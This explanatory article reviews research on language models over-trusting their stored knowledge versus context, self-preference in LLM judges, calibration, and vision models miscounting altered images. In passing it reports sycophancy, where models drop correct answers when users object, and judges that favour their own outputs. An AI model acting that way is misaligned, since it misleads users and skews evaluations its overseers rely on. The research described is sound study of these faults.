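# Self-enhancement bias and over-trust in parametric knowledge in language models

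## What it means for a model to trust its own knowledge too much

Large language models answer questions from two sources. The first is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. The second is context, which is everything the model is given to read when it answers, including the user's message, documents, search results and the output of other tools. The two sources sometimes disagree because the world has changed since training or because one of them was wrong from the start. A model over-trusts its parametric knowledge when it gives that knowledge more weight than its reliability warrants, given the other evidence. Researchers also suspect that models have self-enhancement bias, which is rating one's own answers, abilities or identity higher than an impartial measure supports.

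"Trust" here describes a model's behaviour, meaning which answer it gives and how confidently. The definition doesn't require the model to have beliefs or an opinion of itself.

### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training begins with a program that gives the model the opening words of a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Paris appears as the capital of France many times in that text, so the model comes to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". The weights hold this fact as a tendency to continue certain sentences in certain ways, not as a dated entry that someone typed in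 and could later find and delete. Developers call the product of this stage a base model. Further training to act as an assistant turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind that most people use.

Much of this learning depends on names. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026) anonymised the named people, places and organisations in the training text, and the resulting models relied less on stored facts and more on the evidence they were given. The weights also encode some facts more strongly than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) links this difference to how often and how strongly the fact appeared in training, so a model should encode facts about a minister with ten years of press coverage more strongly than facts about a successor who took office last spring.

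The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. The cutoff is not sharp, because people keep writing about an event for years and the last months before the cutoff get thin coverage. A stale fact is one that was true when the training data was written but no longer is. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina being the men's football world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. *Static Models, Dynamic World*, a survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2026) of how models handle time, traces errors from stale facts to the mismatch between fixed training text and a changing world. It classifies questions by whether a model can get the premises and the answer from its weights.

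Context can make up for an outdated fact in a model's weights without changing them. In retrieval, software picks passages from a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. With a search tool, the model writes its own query and receives the results as additional text.

A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts a model's parametric knowledge. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that states the capital of France is London, followed by a question about France's capital. That context is wrong no matter how recent it is, whereas a match report from the 2026 final is right and the model's memory of 2022 is out of date. So a model should not always believe the context, though *Memory vs. Context?* treats doing so as the usual rule. *Three Regimes* points out that the right choice also depends on the task.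 A model should follow a document when the user asks what the document contains, and resist it when the user asks for the model's own knowledge.

### Over-trust and the errors that resemble it

Judging whether a model gives its own knowledge too much weight requires a standard, usually an ideal reasoner. One example is the "rational receiver" in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which shifts its odds according to how reliable the source is. A wrong answer alone does not show that a model has departed from this standard.

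A wrong answer can come from simple ignorance, when the correct fact is neither recoverable from the weights nor present in the context. A model with a 2025 cutoff and no relevant text in its context cannot know who won a final played in 2026, but it can still qualify its answer. "Argentina, as far as my training data goes" is a good answer, while "Argentina" alone is a poor one if the prompt gives the date.

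Other errors are due to chance. Chatbots commonly draw each word at random from the probabilities that the model assigns, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Asking it twenty times helps distinguish these errors from a stored preference, which produces the same name over and over.

General overconfidence is harder to separate from over-trust. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, and an overconfident model is one whose confidence runs ahead of its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measure the mismatch by expected calibration error. They sort N predictions into ten bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

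ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right has a calibration error of 0.20. But it might be just as overconfident about claims it reads in a document as about claims from its weights, in which case it does not favour its memory. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of eleven models, examines the "hard-easy effect", in which people become more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty is enough to produce this effect. Obscure and recent facts are hard, so a model may seem to over-trust its memory of them only because its confidence does not fall enough on hard questions.

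Sycophancy is the opposite fault, in which a model gives way to a user's view because the user holds it. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) links it to the ease with which models switch position in long conversations when users disagree. A model that drops its answer after the user pastes in an official notice has responded to evidence, but "I don't think that's right" gives it very little reason to change. One model can have both faults, keeping a stale fact despite a good document and abandoning a correct one when a user objects. Averaging over the two kinds of case would make that model look balanced.

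### Where "self-enhancement bias" comes from

The term "self-enhancement" comes from social psychology. In *Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides and Gregg (2008) describe it as, roughly, taking a slanted and flattering view of oneself. Its best-known form is the better-than-average effect, in which too many people rate themselves above others on desirable traits for all of them to be right. In one study they review, even drivers hospitalized after accidents they had caused thought they were no worse than regular drivers.

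Sedikides and Gregg warn against assuming a motive behind the effect. People rate themselves above average at riding a bicycle and below average at riding a unicycle, which suggests that they consider how easy they would find the task and forget that others would find it just as easy or hard. Vanity would not explain why they rate themselves below average on the unicycle. The warning also applies to language models, where researchers observe outputs and have even less access to anything like a motive.

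*Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error* distinguishes bias from error. Someone who rates his own intelligence 8 out of 10 and other people's 5 shows the bias. If his peers rate him 7, he is also in error, but if they rate him 8, he is right about himself. Likewise, a model may have good reason to prefer its own answer or its own memory, so over-trust corresponds to the error.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) brought the term "self-enhancement bias" into research on language models in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, citing 1986 work by the psychologist Jonathon Brown. They studied LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers, and used the term for the possibility that a judge favours answers it generated itself. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one.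 But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because they had little data and the differences were small, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the bias existed. They noted that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

So the name entered the field with a result that the researchers who reported it would not vouch for. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still uses it for judges that handle images as well as text and score their own outputs more generously. The narrower term self-preference is better for this measurable case, in which a model acting as judge favours text it wrote. Self-enhancement bias can then keep its wider sense, which also includes a model's view of its abilities and identity.

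### Two claims that come apart

Over-trust in stored facts and a model's favour for its own answers are different problems, though both sound like a model being too sure of itself. The first concerns whether information comes from the weights or the context. The second concerns who is credited with a statement. A model can write an answer entirely from documents it has just read, so favouring that answer need not involve trusting stored facts.

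Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found both tendencies in the same model. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then showed it advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and let it answer again with its first answer either visible or hidden. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. This difference depended on the first answer being presented as Gemma's own, since the rates were similar when the prompt credited it to a different model (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden).

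In a variant of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so Gemma had no parametric knowledge of them to over-trust. It still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% against 33.2%). In the original task, with its answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory would justify. The same model therefore relied too much on an answer displayed as its own and too little on what it had drawn from its weights. The questions had two options and the adviser was fictitious, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to ordinary conversation, but the results show that a model can favor its own answers without over-trusting its parametric knowledge.

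The "self" that a model favours can depend on a line of text. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, to tell GPT-4o that it was Google's Gemini. In a word-matching task, GPT-4o then paired the positive words with Gemini's name. Its preference had changed although its weights, and the facts stored in them, had not.

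In the reverse case, a model might repeat an outdated name and be just as confident in it when a user proposes it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduce a model's excess confidence in its own answers by presenting them as the user's, but this would not reduce its confidence in the outdated name.

### Four tests that can rule out ignorance

In an invented example, Ana Ruiz directed the port authority of Ellery from 2012 until March 2025, when Tomas Lind succeeded her. A model's training data ends in September 2025 and contains thirteen years of text about Ruiz as director and six months about Lind. In December 2026, a user asks who directs the port. The model answers Ruiz in nineteen of twenty runs, which rules out random error. It may be trusting an outdated fact too much, or it may never have learned that Lind replaced her.

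In the correction test, the researcher supplies the right fact by repeating the question with the port authority's notice of Lind's appointment in the context. The model is then, by definition, no longer ignorant. If it now answers Lind, ignorance is enough to explain its first answer. If it still answers Ruiz, over-trust is the natural explanation. *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of biomedical questions, applies this criterion by counting a case as over-reliance on parametric knowledge when a model keeps a wrong answer despite correct context.

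Before concluding that a model over-trusts its memory, a researcher should rule out other explanations. If the model also misreads a notice about a port absent from its training data, it has a reading problem, whatever it answers about Ellery. The source must also be credible, since an undated post by a stranger would hardly justify changing an answer. Finally, the researcher should try a false notice on a question that the model answers correctly. A model that accepts true and false notices alike has a different problem, believing whatever it reads, which *HealthContradict* counts separately.

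With the recovery test the researcher looks for the newer fact in the weights themselves, and nothing in the context mentions Lind. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, put each question once plainly and once with a date, on the pattern of "As of June 2025, who was the director of the Ellery port authority?" They speak of a parametric temporal conflict when two conditions hold:

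- P(old | question) > P(new | question)
- P(new | question, date) ≫ P(old | question, date)

The outdated name is more probable than the newer one after the plain question, but much less probable after the dated question. They also set aside any fact whose newer answer stays improbable even with the date, treating it as unknown to the model. Their threshold is an average log-probability of −3 per token (a word or piece of a word), or a probability of about 5% each.

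If the dated question brings out Lind's name, the weights already contained it, so ignorance doesn't explain why the plain question produced Ruiz. If Lind's name stays below the threshold, ignorance is the best explanation, although another wording might still have brought it out. This test is narrower than the correction test. Both names come from the weights, so the test can show that an older memory prevailed over a newer one, but not whether the model would also keep its remembered answer when a document contradicts it.

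In the authorship test, only the answer's stated author changes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues place the same answer either in the assistant's turn, where the chat format marks it as the model's own, or in the user's turn, and then ask how confident the model is that it is correct. They call the extra confidence when the answer is in the assistant's turn "ownership bias". Suppose the model is 90% confident in "Ruiz" as its own answer but 65% confident in it as the user's. The model has the same knowledge of Ellery in both cases, so ignorance cannot explain the 25-point gap. Sycophancy cannot explain it either, because it would raise confidence in the user's answer.

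Suppose instead that the model gives "Ruiz" 90% both times. Then it does not favour its own answer. Its confidence may come from never having learned about Lind, or equally from over-trust in the stored name, which this test cannot detect if the model trusts that name equally, whoever gives it. If the two figures differ, the test also does not show which is more accurate. Finding out takes many questions and a measure of calibration. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses a related control for LLM judges. It replaces the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own answer by guessing.

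The search test leaves the choice of source to the model. The researcher states the current date, provides a working search tool and asks who directs the port. If the model searches, finds the notice and answers Lind, its first answer is consistent with ignorance, and it has handled that ignorance properly. If it finds the notice but still answers Ruiz, over-trust is again the natural reading, because the correct fact was in its context. A model that doesn't search is harder to judge. It may not know about Lind, but it has relied on information at least fifteen months old, about a post that changes hands, when checking would have taken a few seconds. Before calling this over-trust, the researcher has to establish that the model does search when asked about a port it has never encountered. If it doesn't, the likelier fault is a poor habit with tools. If the search returns only an old page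 about Ruiz, a model that did not learn Lind's name in training still won't know it after searching.

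## Experiments that show a model evidence against its memory

Researchers have run experiments like the correction test since at least 2021. They ask a model a question, show it a text that contradicts its answer, and count how often the answer changes. But most of the texts are false, and a model should ignore a false text. A model that keeps its remembered answer shows over-trust only if that answer is wrong and the text is accurate.

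### How the design works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a careful version of this experiment in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first asked a model questions, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, without giving it anything to read. They had it write a short background passage to go with each answer (in this case, "Demis Hassabis"), and discarded questions the model said it didn't know the answer to. They then replaced each answer with another of the same type ("Jeff Dean") and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting the new answer.

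A separate program then tested whether each passage supported its answer. Next, the researchers showed the model its own background passage and repeated the question. If the answer changed even then, the memory was not firm, and they dropped the question. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, films and other subjects in the database Wikidata, between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers changed at this step, depending on the model.

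In the test itself, the model reads the contrary passage and chooses between its remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". The usual score is the memorization ratio, where f_m is how often the model gives the remembered answer and f_c how often it gives the contrary one:

M_R = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

A model that gives its remembered answer on 30 questions out of 100, follows the passage on 60 and chooses "uncertain" on 10 has a ratio of 30/90, or 33%. Because the ratio excludes uncertain answers, a model that chose "uncertain" 90 times and gave its remembered answer the other 10 would score 100%. Low scores are also ambiguous because, as Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, they include questions to which the model may never have known the original answer.

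The larger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether the remembered answer is true. ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% wrongly, and Xie and colleagues kept both kinds because wrong answers are also stored in the weights. In one of their examples, the remembered producer of the film *The Cardinal* is Martin Ransohoff, and the contrary passage correctly gives Otto Preminger. In another, the remembered capital of France is Paris, and the contrary passage gives Néma. Keeping the remembered answer raises the ratio equally in both cases, although only the answer about France is correct.

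### From stubborn models to receptive ones

The first results suggested that models keep giving answers they have learned even when the evidence contradicts them. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and substituted a different answer. When they replaced a number with a piece of text, models still gave the original number at least 83% of the time, both on questions from the training set and on new questions whose answers had appeared there. On questions whose answers had not appeared in the training set, models rarely answered from memory.

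A passage that gives a word where a number belongs is poor evidence against a model's remembered answer. Longpre and colleagues noted this, and suggested that relying on memory in such cases might partly protect models against people who plant obviously false answers in a document collection.

Training also affected how much a model relied on memory. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested a model trained with many passages per question. Its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. Reliance on memory rose when the retrieved passages were less likely to contain the answer. This is roughly reasonable behavior, since passages that have usually contained the answer are a good place to look for it.

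Xie and colleagues then showed that models changed their answers much more often when the fabricated evidence was fluent. They made some of the evidence by swapping one name for another, as in "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." Asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C., which the rest of the sentence still points to. Models mostly kept their original answers when shown such texts, and in two model families the larger version did so more than the smaller one. They changed most of their answers when shown fluent passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch. Given two such passages and no evidence supporting the original answer, ChatGPT kept its answer on 3.7% of the PopQA questions and GPT-4 on 8.9%. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which models kept their answers despite a fluent passage, and most involved common sense that is hard to override or a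 passage that did not directly contradict the answer.

The results changed again when models received one passage supporting the remembered answer and one against it. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 65.4% of the time and ChatGPT 43.0%. Two equally credible passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a reasoner should keep its earlier belief. By that standard, GPT-4 did not keep its answer too often and ChatGPT gave its answer up too readily, so Xie and colleagues' description of the results as confirmation bias is premature.

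The test with two passages contradicting the model's memory and one supporting it is better evidence for a bias. If a supporting passage cancelled out one contrary passage, this mixture should have the same effect as a single contrary passage, which changed most answers. But GPT-4 kept the answer from its memory 50.3% of the time. The supporting passage seems to have counted for more than a contrary one, although a second contrary passage that repeats the first may deserve less weight.

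Some of the variation was unrelated to what the models believed. Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage did, so it was largely following whichever passage came last. Irrelevant text could also change a model's answer. Given one unrelated passage, ChatGPT repeated its remembered answer in only 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%.

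### When the task names the source

Most of these experiments assume that the model should follow the passage over its memory. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the conflict the same and changed the task. They started with questions that had more than one acceptable answer and identified the one each model consistently endorsed across several wordings while rejecting the alternative. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model, a plausible one that disagreed, or an implausible one that disagreed. If a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders, a plausible rival explanation is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party held by aliens.

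Conflict between the passage and a model's memory hardly affected scores when the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question. But all six models did worse with contradicting passages when they were told to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory.

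The researchers also ran the reverse task, in which the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradicting passage was implausible. So each source interfered when the model was supposed to use only the other. General over-trust in memory would explain why memory interfered, but not why the passage did. It seems more likely that the model has difficulty ignoring either source.

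Models followed a passage more closely when it also explained why its answer was right. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 25.7% on the memory-only task with a plausible contrary passage, and 4.1% when the passage included such an explanation. On the passage-only task, the explanation raised its score from 70.2% to 85.5%. The wording of the instruction also affected results. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B did much worse on the passage-only task when the passage contradicted its memory, but in a follow-up with reworded instructions it did better with contradictory passages (57.5% against 44.8% under the neutral wording).

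These experiments do not measure over-trust in the strict sense, because Sun and colleagues gave credit for using the source that the instruction named, whether or not that source was right. A model that refused to attribute the grooves on Phobos to an alien party would lose credit for disobeying the instruction, even though it was right about Phobos.

Sun and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own grading. They had GPT-4o and human graders compare the same 50 free-text answers with reference answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between the human graders and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The answer being graded repeated this advice, while the reference answer said only that home treatment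 was possible. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a judge model can use its own knowledge in place of the reference answer. The sample is small and the example extreme, so the finding is a reason to check LLM judges for this problem but only weak evidence of how large the problem is.

### An attempt to reconcile the results

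*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that the earlier studies disagree because they tested different situations. If the model sees only a document that contradicts its memory, the quality of the document should matter most. If the model has already committed to an answer, the strength of its memory should matter most. If the instruction names a source, the instruction should determine which source the model uses.

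The test used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each planted claim was a single sentence giving a randomly drawn answer of the right type, such as David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the planted answer. The first two columns cover the most-viewed subjects, and the last covers 100 questions at all levels of fame.

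| Model | Famous subject, claim alone | Famous subject, after the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the planted answer every time. When the models had answered first, they were less likely to adopt claims about more famous subjects. Llama, for example, adopted 84.6% of the claims about obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about famous ones. Across the five models, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of adopting the claim by 31% to 40%. For Gemini, the effect disappeared under some ways of counting evasive replies.

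The middle column is hard to interpret because the prompt changed more than one thing. It showed the model's earlier answer as the model's own turn in the conversation, and it introduced the claim with the words "New source disagrees." Across all 450 questions, GPT-5.5 adopted the claim in 84.0% of cases with this prompt, compared with 98.2% when a different prompt only told it what it had said before. Part of the difference may come from announcing a disagreement, and part from showing the model its own answer. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, showing Gemma its own answer made it less likely to change that answer, even when it had no memory to rely on. Neither change explains why the model gave up famous facts less often than obscure ones, so the strength of the memory probably mattered too.

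The explanation for the first disagreement, between Longpre and Xie, is also less certain than it seems. *Three Regimes* attributes the disagreement to the coherence of the documents but did not vary coherence in its own experiment. Xie and colleagues did vary it, and their comparison supports the explanation. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the disagreement also depends on how often the passages a model saw in training contained the right answer.

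The results of *Three Regimes* also seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 adopted only 6.1% of the planted answers in *Three Regimes*, but GPT-5.2, under a similar instruction, scored only 33.7% against the plausible passages in Sun and colleagues' study. The two studies used different texts as well as different models. *Three Regimes* used one random sentence and warned that the document might contain errors, whereas Sun and colleagues used full passages defending an answer that had support in a real source. Telling a model to rely on memory probably works against crude falsehoods but often fails when the text argues well for its answer.

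Because the planted answers were random, almost all of them were false, so the models that resisted them were not over-trusting their memories. If anything, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 showed the opposite fault in the first column, where they gave up well-known facts for one unsupported sentence. But even this may not be a fault, because when a prompt consists of a statement followed by a question about it, the user may only want to know what the statement says.

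When the prompt merely reported Llama's earlier answer, Llama adopted the planted claim in 83.0% of cases where that answer had been wrong and in 56.6% of cases where it had been right. The other four models in the study showed no clear difference, so in this comparison none of the five kept wrong answers more often than correct ones.

### Sound corrections to wrong answers

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues tested for over-trust more directly in 2024 by giving models real documents that corrected their wrong answers. According to Sun and colleagues, the models accepted these corrections more reliably than experiments with artificial texts had suggested. But they were more likely to repeat their mistake if the document mentioned the wrong answer, even in passing.

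Suppose a model has memorized the wrong opening year for a bridge, 1931, and then reads an encyclopedia article that says work began in 1931 and the bridge opened in 1934. If the model still answers 1931, it may be favoring text that agrees with its memory, or it may have confused the two dates, as it might have done with no memory of the bridge. An experiment could help separate these explanations by comparing how often the model answers 1931 with how often it picks another wrong date that the article mentions just as prominently.

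Also in 2024, Wu, Wu and Zou introduced *ClashEval*, which varied how far the text departed from the model's belief. The distance matters because a reader with some knowledge of a subject should accept a small correction more easily than a wild one from the same source. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, built on its measures and separated the two cases that a memorization ratio mixes together:

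- Correct adherence = P(model keeps its answer | its answer was right and the source is wrong)
- Correct deference = P(model adopts the source's answer | its answer was wrong and the source is right)

An ideal model would score 1 on both measures. A model that over-trusted its memory would score high on the first and low on the second, and a model that accepted all the evidence it was shown would do the reverse.

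The researchers tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each question appeared in 13 versions, which varied whether a user, a document, both or neither asserted an answer, and whether that answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 78% to 90% of true corrections (correct deference), depending on the questions and the source, but kept only 31% to 41% of their right answers when a source contradicted them (correct adherence).

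This is the clearest result on text, and it is mainly evidence against over-trust. Even the 10% to 22% may overstate the problem, because the assertions gave no reasons and a model can sensibly reject an unsupported claim. However, some of the wrong answers were probably guesses between multiple-choice options, which a model has little reason to keep, and the mathematics questions depend more on calculation than on stored facts. The experiment therefore does not show how models treat a wrong answer that thousands of training documents have reinforced.

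Li and colleagues also estimated how much each source influenced the models' answers, using a logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, a correct memory multiplied those odds by about 70. A correct assertion multiplied them by about 8 if it came from a user and by about 11 if it came from a document. GPT-4o answered about 87% of these questions correctly without help, so its heavy reliance on memory may be justified. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, and training after the base stage strengthened the preference for documents in both the Llama and Qwen families.

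Presentation also made a large difference here. The researchers rewrote the bare assertions to refer to the details of the question, without making them more reliable. Averaged over all 27 models, the influence of memory on the everyday questions fell by nearly half, from an odds multiplier of 25.7 to 13.7.

Training can make a model less willing to defer to the assertions it is shown, including correct ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on questions accompanied by a mixture of true and false assertions. The model then kept its correct answers more often, with correct adherence rising from 0.18 to 0.67, but it accepted fewer valid corrections, with correct deference falling from 0.92 to 0.65. Instructing the reasoning version of the same model to rely only on its own knowledge raised correct adherence from 0.45 to 0.57 without making it less receptive to correct assertions.

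### Pictures that contradict what a model knows

Vision-language models take images as well as text, which gives researchers another way to set evidence against memory. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven open models a false sentence about a celebrity, building or artwork, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. They then asked about the same subject, identifying it sometimes by name and sometimes with a picture.

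Models were often more likely to give the remembered answer when the question showed a picture of its subject instead of naming it. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country of a building in 2.2% of cases when the question named the building and in 83.0% when it showed a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the remembered artist of an artwork in 4.0% of cases with the name and 52.2% with a picture. The gap was small or absent for celebrities' birth years. Gemma-3-27B showed little difference on most questions, and for artists it gave the remembered answer slightly more often when the question named the artwork.

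Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to timing within the network's series of layers. When the subject appears by name, early layers connect the name with the false sentence and weaken the later steps that would retrieve stored facts. A picture takes more layers to turn into a recognized subject, so the connection comes too late to weaken those steps. To test this, the researchers fed the picture's internal representation from a late layer back into the first layer. Remembered answers became much less common, and in some cases about as rare as for named subjects. Asking the models to reason step by step was less effective: it narrowed the gap in Gemma-3-12B, but the gap remained in the other two models tested.

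The experiment used only questions that the models could answer correctly, and every contrary sentence was false, so relying on memory gave the right answer. But whether a question shows the Eiffel Tower or names it has no bearing on whether the tower is in Tokyo. At least some of the weight that these models give to memory therefore depends on how quickly they recognize the subject, not on how reliable the memory is.

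In counting experiments, the evidence is the picture itself. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Pumas generally have four legs, but that remembered fact gives the wrong answer for this picture. Because the image shows the correct count, a wrong answer can't be explained by missing information.

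Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer the researchers had predicted from the familiar version. Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour from GPT-5 and Grok-4. The average includes two tasks that depend less clearly on stored knowledge. One used yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, close to chance. The other used invented grids in which one cell broke the pattern, so any bias towards the expected answer came from the neighbouring cells. Accuracy was far lower where a strong memory was available, at 2.1% for animals' legs and 6.1% for logos.

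To test whether the errors came from a failure to perceive the image, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's image-processing component. The classifier identified the leg count with 95.26% accuracy, so the model had the correct information but its answers did not reflect it. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 points and cut the share of familiar answers by more than half. Adding the subject's name to the image lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that recognizing the subject helps produce the wrong count.

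Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image improved their accuracy only marginally. When OpenAI's o4-mini was given tools to crop and enlarge images, it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. Two models with special training in counting did better, with an average accuracy of 36.02%.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested the same idea with new images and newer models. They made 554 pairs of images, one normal and one edited to change the count, and kept most of the counts small so that counting would be easy. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each image for only a few seconds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9%, the highest score on the normal images, to 47.5%. The best result on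 the edited images was 64.6%, from the open model Gemma-4-31B. These figures are higher than those of Vo and colleagues, but the two studies used different images, so the difference does not measure how much models have improved.

About 77% of the wrong answers on edited images gave the usual count. Models missed removals more often than additions, giving the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with a part missing and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture, rather than the wording, triggers the memory.

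Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main comparison with the models' reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on the edited images by only 3.8 points on average, but they did not repeat this with the study's two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also increased the open models' attention to the parts that had to be counted. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points without adding any information, so the models had not been using some of the evidence they already had.

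These two studies meet the condition for over-trust better than most of the experiments with text, because the remembered answer is wrong for the picture, the picture is sound, and there is independent evidence that the models take in at least part of what it shows. The models' answers could still be reasonable guesses, since five-legged pumas are extremely rare and a viewer who couldn't see the legs clearly would be right to guess four. Alzahrani and colleagues in effect tested this explanation by telling the models that some images contained digital alterations, that counts might be unrealistic, and that they should count only what they could see. After that warning the usual count was no longer a safe guess, but average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

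## Experiments with facts that have changed

When a fact changes, a model's training text may contain both versions. The model may then give the outdated answer even though its weights also hold the newer one, which is a conflict between two memories with no document involved. It may also give the outdated answer because it never learned the newer one. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out what the weights hold, and a model's stated training cutoff is a poor guide to that.

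### Why weights hold several versions of a fact

Far more text describes a long-serving office-holder than a recent successor. Most of it is in the present tense, and the old reports remain after the office changes hands. Developers also shuffle the texts before training, as Fierro, Garneau and colleagues note in *MuLan* (2024), so only dates and other hints in the texts, not their order in training, can indicate which of two versions of a fact is newer.

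A model's training texts are often older than its training cutoff suggests. For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well various models predicted each version by calculating perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. They call the date of the best-predicted version the model's effective cutoff for that source.

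Models trained on the Pile, a text collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best predicted article versions from that month. But RedPajama, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best predicted versions from 2019. One Falcon model was trained on web pages dating up to February 2023, which excluded Wikipedia's own site but included copies of its articles on other sites. It best predicted the versions from around January 2020.

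Cheng and colleagues give two causes: new web crawls bring in many old pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. As a result, several old versions of an article can outnumber the new one. The effective cutoff also depends on the source. For *New York Times* articles, the effective cutoffs of the models they could test matched the stated ones. However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a page's wording, and a model that best predicts the 2019 wording may still name the right president for 2022.

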